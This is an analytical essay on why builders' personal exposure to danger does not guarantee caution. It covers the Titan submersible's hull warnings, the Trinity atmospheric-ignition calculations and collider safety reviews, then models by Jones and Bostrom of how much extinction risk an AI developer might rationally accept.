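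Two one-third scale models of this second hull failed in testing. One imploded at a simulated depth of 2,800 metres, and the other showed signs of imminent failure at 2,500. The Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the fibre and adopted the five-layer method to reduce them, but never built a model that way to see how it would fail. It pressure-tested the finished hull once, to the equivalent of 4,200 metres. It then made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the wreck.

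OceanGate relied on two kinds of sensor to warn of trouble. Eight acoustic sensors picked up the small cracking sounds that carbon fibre makes as it breaks, and 16 strain gauges measured how much the hull squeezed or stretched. Thirty acoustic "hits" in one dive gave the pilot a yellow warning, and 50 gave a red one, which meant he should abort. The count reset to zero on each dive. OceanGate had chosen these thresholds from the noises made by its earlier hull and models, which it had built by different methods, and nobody knew what a five-layer hull would sound like as it approached failure.

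### The two men who objected

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan hull in January 2018. He reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers and tiny holes) in the pieces cut from its ends. In a meeting that Rush called and recorded on January 19, he told the group that they had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that it was now fundamentally the opposite of the approach he wanted. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

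The recording is the best evidence of what Rush believed. In the transcript, an exhibit in the US Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* document library, Rush says that he has no desire to die and thinks the project is one of the safest things he will ever do. He had a reason to sound confident, because he was talking to an employee he was about to dismiss. But his later conduct was consistent with what he said, since he took the first hull to nearly 4,000 metres alone in December 2018.

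Lochridge complained to the federal workplace-safety agency but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him. The US Coast Guard thinks a prompt investigation might have made OceanGate comply with the rules or give up its Titanic trips. Dozens of people in the submersible industry also signed a letter in 2018 warning that Rush's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. They never formally sent it, but Rush knew what it contained. He told one signatory that independent certification was too expensive and "not doable".

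In 2019 people aboard the first hull heard cracking on several dives, and that June an employee found a hairline crack in the cylinder. The crack had grown from a delamination, the kind of fault Lochridge had reported. The director of engineering, Tony Nissen, told Rush that the hull was no longer usable and refused to sign off on that summer's Titanic expedition. He too lost his job. OceanGate cancelled the trip, sent the hull for testing and scrapped it.

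### Dive 80 and after

On July 15, 2022, Titan's second hull was nearing the surface after dive 80, a count that includes the first hull's dives, when the people inside and the crew of a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Staff told the passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

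The data did show a change, but OceanGate's plots hid it. Staff drew strain and depth as separate lines against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB plotted strain directly against depth. Since pressure rises steadily with depth, a sound hull should give a straight line, and this one did up to dive 80. On the next three dives, the line bent at shallow depths and then straightened out. The NTSB explains this as the separation of two layers of the hull, which responded to the water separately near the surface and were pushed back together by the pressure deeper down. The acoustic alarm gave no warning on those dives.

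Separated layers matter because a cylinder under pressure can fail by buckling, and a wall's resistance to buckling rises roughly with the cube of its thickness. Investigators found separations in the wreckage between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth, which would have turned a five-inch wall into walls of one, two and two inches. If they could slide freely past each other, their combined resistance, as a share of the original, would be about

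$$\frac{1^3 + 2^3 + 2^3}{5^3} = \frac{17}{125} \approx 14\%$$

With only the first separation, it would be 65/125, or 52 percent. These figures are crude upper estimates of the damage, because the separations probably did not run through the whole hull at first. Titan returned to the Titanic on dives 81 and 82 and survived both.

OceanGate then left it uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland for much of the winter, where any water in the hull could freeze and expand. Money was short, and during the 2023 season the company towed Titan behind its support ship for more than 2,900 nautical miles instead of carrying it on deck. On dive 87 its launch platform tilted by 45 degrees, and waves slammed the submersible against the platform for about 45 minutes. The US Coast Guard found no evidence that anyone inspected the hull afterwards. Dive 88, six days later, was the first of the year to go deeper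 than ten metres, and the hull failed at about 3,350 metres.

The agencies disagree slightly about how the hull finally failed. The US Coast Guard suspects that a glued joint at the front gave way, while the NTSB thinks that part of the cylinder buckled. Both think the damage began on dive 80 and that OceanGate should not have kept using the hull. According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, the Coast Guard's board said that Rush might have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

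Rush had heard the warnings but seems to have disbelieved them. "See what happens" could mean that he knew he was gambling with his life, but nothing else he is known to have said suggests he thought the odds were bad. His customers had paid up to $250,000 each, and by 2023 his company was asking staff to go without pay for a while, so he may have been confident partly because he needed Titan to work.

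Each safe return must also have looked like proof that Titan was safe. The vessel reached the Titanic 13 times without disaster. But even if the risk had been the same on every trip, 13 safe trips could not rule out a risk as high as about 20 percent per trip, since a vessel that dangerous would survive 13 trips about one time in 20. The risk was in fact rising, because the hull was getting weaker.

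### What a leader's presence tells other people

A passenger who sees the chief executive climb in may reasonably feel safer. How much safer he should feel depends on how the executive decides. Let $S$ mean that the vessel is safe, $D$ that it is dangerous and $B$ that the leader boards. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is safe once he has boarded:

$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(D \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid D)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(D)}$$

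Suppose the passenger starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vessel is safe. A leader with good judgement boards a safe vessel nine times in ten and a dangerous one only once in ten, so his boarding raises the odds to 81 to 1. An overconfident leader boards nine times in ten whether or not the vessel is safe, so his boarding leaves the odds at 9 to 1. His presence proves that he sincerely believes the vessel is safe, which rules out the kind of deception that cigarette executives practised, but it is not evidence that he is right.

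Nissen, who had designed the first hull, later told investigators that he would not dive in it because he did not trust the people who operated it. Passengers would have learned much more from his refusal than from Rush's willingness to go.

The US Coast Guard blames the Titan passengers' false sense of security on Rush's claims about the vessel's strength and on inflated numbers, such as a dive count that included 49 dives by the scrapped hull. Investigators do not say that passengers trusted Titan because Rush was aboard. His presence probably added to their trust, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

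Rush's authority and his presence on the dives together also made it hard to object. He was in effect OceanGate's safety officer and main pilot as well as its chief executive, so he set the limits, decided whether to dive within them and piloted the submersible. In 2022 a contractor raised several safety concerns, including the bang on dive 80. A director told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. The threat of dismissal probably silenced more people than Rush's example did, but his willingness to dive let the company treat anyone's fear as a lack of nerve.

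### Leaders who came back

Thomson, Nedelin and Rush are famous because they died, whereas leaders who ride in their own machines and come home attract less attention.

Examples of leaders who travelled safely in their own machines are easy to find. In the summer of 1930 R101's privately built rival, R100, flew to Canada and back with its deputy chief engineer, the novelist Nevil Shute, on board. Colmore went too, which may have made him more comfortable about R101. In 2012 the film director James Cameron went alone to the deepest point in the ocean in an experimental submersible he had helped design. After Titan's loss he said an uncertified vessel should not carry passengers. Victor Vescovo, an American investor, paid for the submersible Limiting Factor and piloted it to the bottom of all five oceans.

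Limiting Factor was independently certified. The NTSB lists nine active crewed submersibles, apart from Titan, that can dive below 4,000 metres. All nine were covered by either a classification society, which checks a vessel's design and construction, or a military standard. The US Coast Guard credits such protocols with the industry's strong safety record. However, Cameron returned safely in an uncertified vessel, and careful owners are more likely to seek certification, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of outside checks. Still, the owner's presence aboard does not distinguish Titan from the others.

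OceanGate's cancelled 2019 expedition offers a closer comparison, because Rush was also running the company then and customers were already booked. An employee had found a visible crack, Nissen, the engineer in charge, refused to approve the dive, and the company stopped. Three years later there was a bang but no visible crack or alarm, and the company kept diving. Rush may have stopped in 2019 only because Nissen left him little choice. But the two decisions are at least consistent with Rush being unwilling to dive in a hull he knew was broken, and not believing it was broken until he could see the damage.

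## The Trinity ignition calculation: a danger to everyone, judged by those exposed

In 1942 a small group of American physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb could kill everyone, themselves included, because one of them feared it might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. No other historical case comes so close to shared catastrophic exposure, and people still cite it in arguments about AI. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people on the Manhattan Project thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran their test anyway. The feared reaction involved nitrogen, not oxygen, and by the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, the physicists who had studied the problem most closely had concluded that it would not happen.

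### Teller's suggestion

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley. Edward Teller was already thinking about a bomb that would use the heat of fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, to fuse light ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only at very high temperatures. Teller asked whether the heat of fission might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the world.

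Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". By his account, he soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned.

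According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton met Oppenheimer at the station and drove him to his holiday house on a lake in Michigan. Compton recalled in his memoir that they agreed more experiments were needed to rule out the danger. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe puts it in 1942, as do Wiescher and Langanke. The two men decided to continue work on the bomb while estimating the risk.

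Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered to make the trip. He was speaking forty years later, after the story had long irritated him, and may have remembered being more certain than he was. But he did the calculation while others were still alarmed, and later work supported his conclusion.

### Compton's threshold, Fermi's bet and Conant's fright

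The most repeated number in the story is the highest risk that Compton would accept. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about him in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. In a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that Compton would not have gone on if the chance of vaporising the earth had been "more than approximately three in one million", and that calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan's retelling changes this to one in three million, which would be nine times stricter.

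There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. She had no scientific training, and many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. The surviving Los Alamos report on ignition compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or the better ones that followed, so Compton may have gone on worrying after the others stopped. Compton may even have set a private limit, but there is no evidence that the project applied one.

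If Compton did choose the three-in-a-million limit, he was thinking of more than his own life, since a pilot at the Navy's 1953 death rate ran that risk of dying in under three minutes of flying. He reportedly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But the limit was loose for a danger to everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals an average loss of about 7,000 lives. Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and the philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the species, which is a thirtieth of Compton's figure.

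Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, offered to take bets at Trinity on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, trusted the physicists' conclusion. But the flash was far brighter and longer than he expected, and he recalled that his first thought was that something had gone wrong and the reaction they had joked about minutes earlier had begun.

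### What report LA-602 calculated

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, entitled *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy. For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, N\, \langle \sigma v \rangle\, Q$$

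Here $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about $4 \times 10^{19}$. The cross section $\sigma$ is the target area one nucleus presents to another, $v$ is their relative speed, and the brackets mean an average over the speeds in the hot air. $Q$ is the energy released by one fusion. The factor of a half appears because each fusion uses two nuclei.

Nobody had measured $\sigma$ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They set $\sigma$ at 2 barns (a barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres), in effect assuming that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. As a check, they repeated the calculation with a smaller value at low energies, where repulsion keeps the nuclei apart. They also assumed that every fusion released the largest possible yield, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which comes from the reaction that makes magnesium and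 an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

The losses come from electrons. At these temperatures air breaks up into bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they escape and the energy goes with them. The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{energy lost to radiation}}{\text{energy gained from fusion}}$$

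As long as $S$ is greater than 1, the air cools faster than the reaction heats it, and the burning dies out. At lower temperatures $S$ is in the thousands. It falls as the air gets hotter and reaches a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Trinity heated the air to a few million degrees.

No bomb could have come near heating enough air to that temperature. An alpha particle from the fusion travels about 57 metres through air, so in a smaller ball most of them would escape and take their energy with them. A ball of that radius contains about $4 \times 10^{31}$ nuclei. Bringing the nuclei alone to 10 MeV takes

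$$E = \tfrac{3}{2} \times 4 \times 10^{31} \times 10 \text{ MeV} = 6 \times 10^{32} \text{ MeV}$$

which is about 23,000 megatons of TNT, or more than a million times Trinity's energy. The report estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating air in this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million. Nitrogen can also fuse into carbon and oxygen, and these heavier fragments stop sooner, so a ball of about 7 metres would do. But that reaction releases less energy, which makes the safety factor larger. In a big enough ball the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. Physicists call this the Compton effect, after the man who had worried on the lake.

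These arguments support one another. If the true cross section had been 60 percent larger than assumed, fusion would have matched the energy losses at the most dangerous temperature, but no bomb could have heated the air that far. The report's conclusion still leaves open a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental foundation.

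### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, but popular accounts often place it before the test. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates the publication of Teller and Konopinski's findings to about six months before Trinity, as does an online essay, *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*. The error makes the physicists look better prepared than the record can prove, because it presents a report written after the test as the safety check for it.

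The physicists had certainly done some of the work by July 1945. Bethe made his estimate in 1942 and later dated Konopinski's papers to before the test as well. Historians have found references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, though it seems never to have been published. David Hawkins wrote in the project's official technical history in 1947 that energy losses would exceed gains "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. So the wartime conclusion was probably the same as the one in LA-602, but nobody can say how much of the detail they had worked out by then.

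Three months after the Trinity test, while promoting the hydrogen bomb, Teller told Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the new weapon igniting the air. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller had a motive to make Trinity sound riskier, since that made his own project look safer. But he had done the calculations and was speaking soon after the test, and his statement is hard to reconcile with Bethe's memory that everything was absolutely clear.

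The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary came even later. Wiescher and Langanke report that nobody had measured nitrogen fusion at the time of Trinity. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure it. Because of secrecy, the young physicists who did the work did not learn why the results were wanted. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, which would at least double the minimum safety factor.

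In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for a modern calculation. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published one in 1979. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that an explosion of 20 million megatons could set off the oceans if they held about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's in 1961, released 50 megatons.

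### The chance that the argument is wrong

With hindsight the risk at Trinity was zero, but the physicists had to act on an argument that might have contained a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this possibility matters when a calculated risk is very small. Let $r$ be the risk that a safety report calculates, $q$ the chance that its argument is wrong, and $d$ the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. The total risk $R$ is then

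$$R = r\,(1 - q) + d\,q$$

A report supplies only $r$, the risk if its reasoning holds. Suppose that figure is three in a million, as Buck's story has it. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

$$0.000003 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000013$$

or about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit. Most of the risk now comes from the possible mistake. The last two figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a flawed argument brought only a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total would barely rise above three in a million.

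Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Assuming that one argument in a thousand fails is therefore not pessimistic. Physics may do better, but many mistakes never lead to a retraction. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is far harder to estimate, and critics object that such reasoning could forbid anything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. An atomic bomb did have a suspected mechanism. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail, which is why LA-602's several lines of argument matter more than its margin of 1.6.

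Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory, Los Alamos, made a large mistake about fusion. On March 1, 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute nothing, but it supplied more of the energy than the other form. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

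Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Castle Bravo error undermines confidence in the ignition work, since by 1954 the scientists knew more about fusion and had spent longer on the calculation. The comparison is fair about the kind of error, because the Castle Bravo designers overlooked a reaction and LA-602 had warned that it might have missed a way of burning. It is less fair about the size of the error, because the designers were trying to predict the yield correctly and were likely to err in either direction, whereas the ignition calculation exaggerated the danger at every doubtful step. A threefold error in the fusion rate would have eliminated the 1.6 margin but not the hundred-million-fold shortfall in the bomb's energy.

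### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, the alarm began when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm a fear about black holes. He mentioned in passing another speculative possibility, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. He called this "not plausible", but reporters began asking about it.

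The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that the dangers were "firmly excluded" and that there was no reason to delay. One of its main arguments was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years with at least as much energy as RHIC's collisions without destroying it.

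Unlike LA-602, which stayed secret until the 1970s, the collider work was open, and outsiders soon found faults in it. A separate group of physicists had put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year, which the first version of the Brookhaven review described as a hundred million times below the level required for safety. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that, taken literally, this would make a 20 percent chance of destroying the earth each year acceptable. The reviewers had made a slip in the wording and did not hold that view. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), they declined in a later version to say what level of risk was acceptable and admitted that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds based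 on observation.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a deeper flaw in the safety argument. The earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the times at which planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The new figure was reassuring, but RHIC had already run for five years on a flawed argument. Ord and colleagues also count about 30 steps in the two-in-a-billion estimate. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

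For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would still carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays and survived. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning. Both colliders went ahead. The open reviews improved the arguments, but the people who judged them good enough were still mostly physicists who wanted the machines to run.

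### The people nobody asked

The Los Alamos physicists investigated the danger, which is the mildest form of restraint, and they did it properly. They took the alarming idea to a superior within weeks, assigned able people to study it, and chose assumptions that made the danger look worse. The calculations ruled out the danger before anyone had to choose between the bomb and the world, so Compton's declaration that he would rather accept Nazi rule was never tested. Hitler offers a small contrast. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star, but also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire and that he would not live to see it. The joke suggests that he did not feel threatened by a danger he expected to come after his death.

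Ord approves of the scientists' effort to check the danger but criticizes the conditions they worked under. Secrecy prevented external review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to conclude that the test was safe. He suggests that a "red team" could have argued against proceeding while a separate group worked on the problem independently. Both were possible within wartime secrecy. He also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough. Their own exposure gave them a reason to want the right answer, but the rest of the world still had no say in the decision.

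Percy Bridgman, a high-pressure physicist and Nobel laureate, made a similar complaint in 1946, when the military was planning an underwater test that he worried might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the argument was. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it is not clear that it changed anything.

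The project took much less care over fallout, a smaller but real danger. Weeks before Trinity, Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that fallout could be dangerous well beyond the site. The Army placed soldiers and trucks nearby in case it had to evacuate people, but told the area's ranching families and small towns nothing, to keep the test secret. Observers at one shelter drove off when their instruments suggested that the radioactive cloud was coming their way, but residents had no instruments and did not know about the cloud. Afterward, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

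Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a strip nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test of that size where nobody lived within 150 miles. Nobody evacuated the families in the strip, who went on drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows. In 1990 the United States began compensating people downwind of its later tests in Nevada, but it did not include those downwind of Trinity until 2025.

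## Weighing one's own death against the expected gain

Arthur Compton reportedly would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of destroying the world. A developer who cared only about her own remaining years could rationally accept a one-in-two risk, because she will die anyway and an AI system that speeds up medical research might postpone her death by decades. Few of the people in the earlier cases could hope for this, since a faster aircraft or a lighter submarine would not have made its builder live longer.

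### A rule in life-years

Suppose a person has $L_0$ years left to live. If a project succeeds she expects $L_1$ years, and if it fails she dies at once. When the chance of failure is $p$, going ahead gives her $(1-p)L_1$ years on average. That is more than $L_0$ whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

If she has 25 years left to live and would expect 50 if the gamble succeeded, she gains years on average by accepting any risk of immediate death below 50 percent. The table applies this rule to hypothetical cases.

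| Case | Years without the project | Years if it succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, medicine adds 25 years | 50 | 75 | 33% |
| 25 years left, medicine adds 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Aged 75, medicine adds 25 years | 12 | 37 | 68% |
| 25 years left, no life extension, fame worth 5 years | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| 25 years left, medicine adds 25, fame worth 10 | 25 | 60 | 58% |
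| 25 years left, plus a child with 70, medicine adds 25 to each | 95 | 145 | 34% |
| 25 years left, medicine adds 25, plus 1,000 years of future people's lives | 1,025 | 1,050 | 2.4% |

Older people accept more risk because they have less to lose. Fame can be measured by the number of years someone would give up to have it, and it matters much less than a large gain in lifespan. A parent who values her child's years as highly as her own accepts less risk, but only because the child gains proportionately less. If the project doubled both lives, her limit would return to 50 percent. Counting future people lowers the acceptable risk most, provided they would live about equally well without the project.

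The rule values the fiftieth year of life as much as the first, but most people probably don't. Bostrom (2026) remarks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added. Health economists estimate how quickly extra years lose value, and the typical figure that Bostrom uses lowers the 50 percent limit to about 40 percent.

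### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. He imagines a planner who counts everyone equally and can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1 percent to show how the trade-off works.

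The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, which Jones writes as $v(c)$. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of American life at around $250,000, so $v$ is now about 6. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so $v$ rises. The planner should run the AI until

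$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction. Here the ratio is 10, so the planner stops when $v$ has climbed from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the ratio would be 5, which is already below 6, and the planner should never start.

How long $v$ takes to reach 10 depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The planner then stops only once people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, the planner stops once consumption has risen 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

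Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently improves life. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept. In two columns, the AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
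|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth is barely better than ordinary rapid growth. The benefit of longer lives is not limited in this way, so it raises the acceptable risk to more than one in four.

This distinction matters for AI executives, most of whom are already rich. If Jones's formula also holds for an individual and $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average should accept a risk of only about 0.7 percent for infinite consumption. If the death rate also halved, she should still accept about 25 percent. Being rich should therefore make her much less willing to gamble for money but hardly less willing to gamble for a longer life.

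Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view would lower the limits. He also points out that waiting might make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that possibility to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version includes cases in which the planner should pause.

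### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread concern about superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Maximizing expected life-years would then allow any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, according to the tables in the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

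The 97 percent depends on caring about the year 3000 as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, the limit falls to about 44 percent. It also depends on having no alternative but never to launch. Bostrom therefore lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of dying now, $m_1$ the chance after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, his solution amounts to launching once that risk has fallen to

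$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19 percent, and someone who starts with a 50 percent risk should wait a little over nine years. Faster research makes waiting more worthwhile. If the risk halves every year, she should wait until it falls to about 3 percent. A 75-year-old with 12 years left has less time to wait, so at the slower rate of research he should launch when the risk is about 44 percent.

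A purely selfish person who believed the danger was large would delay, often for years, which partly supports the view that developers' own exposure will make them careful. But she would then launch at a risk that almost anyone would call reckless in an airliner. Bostrom also argues that safety research would go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. He adds that comfortable, secure people should want a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor, although some individuals may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

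The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future. A commenter on the forum copy compared the assumption to asking what someone should do if they wanted to live and did not mind killing others. The commenter added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a complicated ethics and did not endorse it as the whole.

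His restriction is hard to defend as a guide for governments, but it suits the question of what fear for one's own life can achieve. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. He therefore thought that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. Presumably, a technique that cut the risk from 60 percent to 30 percent could persuade someone to launch who would otherwise have held back.

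### How belief bends to fit the work

Every number in these calculations is a guess by someone with a stake in the answer. A developer who wants to continue can lower her estimate of the danger or raise her estimate of the medical benefits, perhaps without noticing. Stockton Rush, for example, had a strong interest in concluding that Titan's hull was sound.

George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this process in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and keep those beliefs once they have adopted them. In their model, workers in a dangerous job dislike being afraid, so some come to believe the job is safe. When useful safety equipment later goes on sale, those workers don't buy it.

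In simplified form, let $q$ be the true chance of an accident, $A$ the harm it would do and $C$ the price of equipment that would prevent it. Let $F$ be the cost of living with enough fear to make the worker buy it. Denial suits her when

$$F > qA - C$$

Suppose a worker faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would harm her as much as losing $1 million, and safety equipment costs $600. Without the equipment, her expected loss is $1,000, which is $400 more than the equipment costs. If avoiding the fear is worth more than $400 to her, she is better off believing that the job is safe. Akerlof and Dickens showed that a law requiring the equipment could leave such workers better off.

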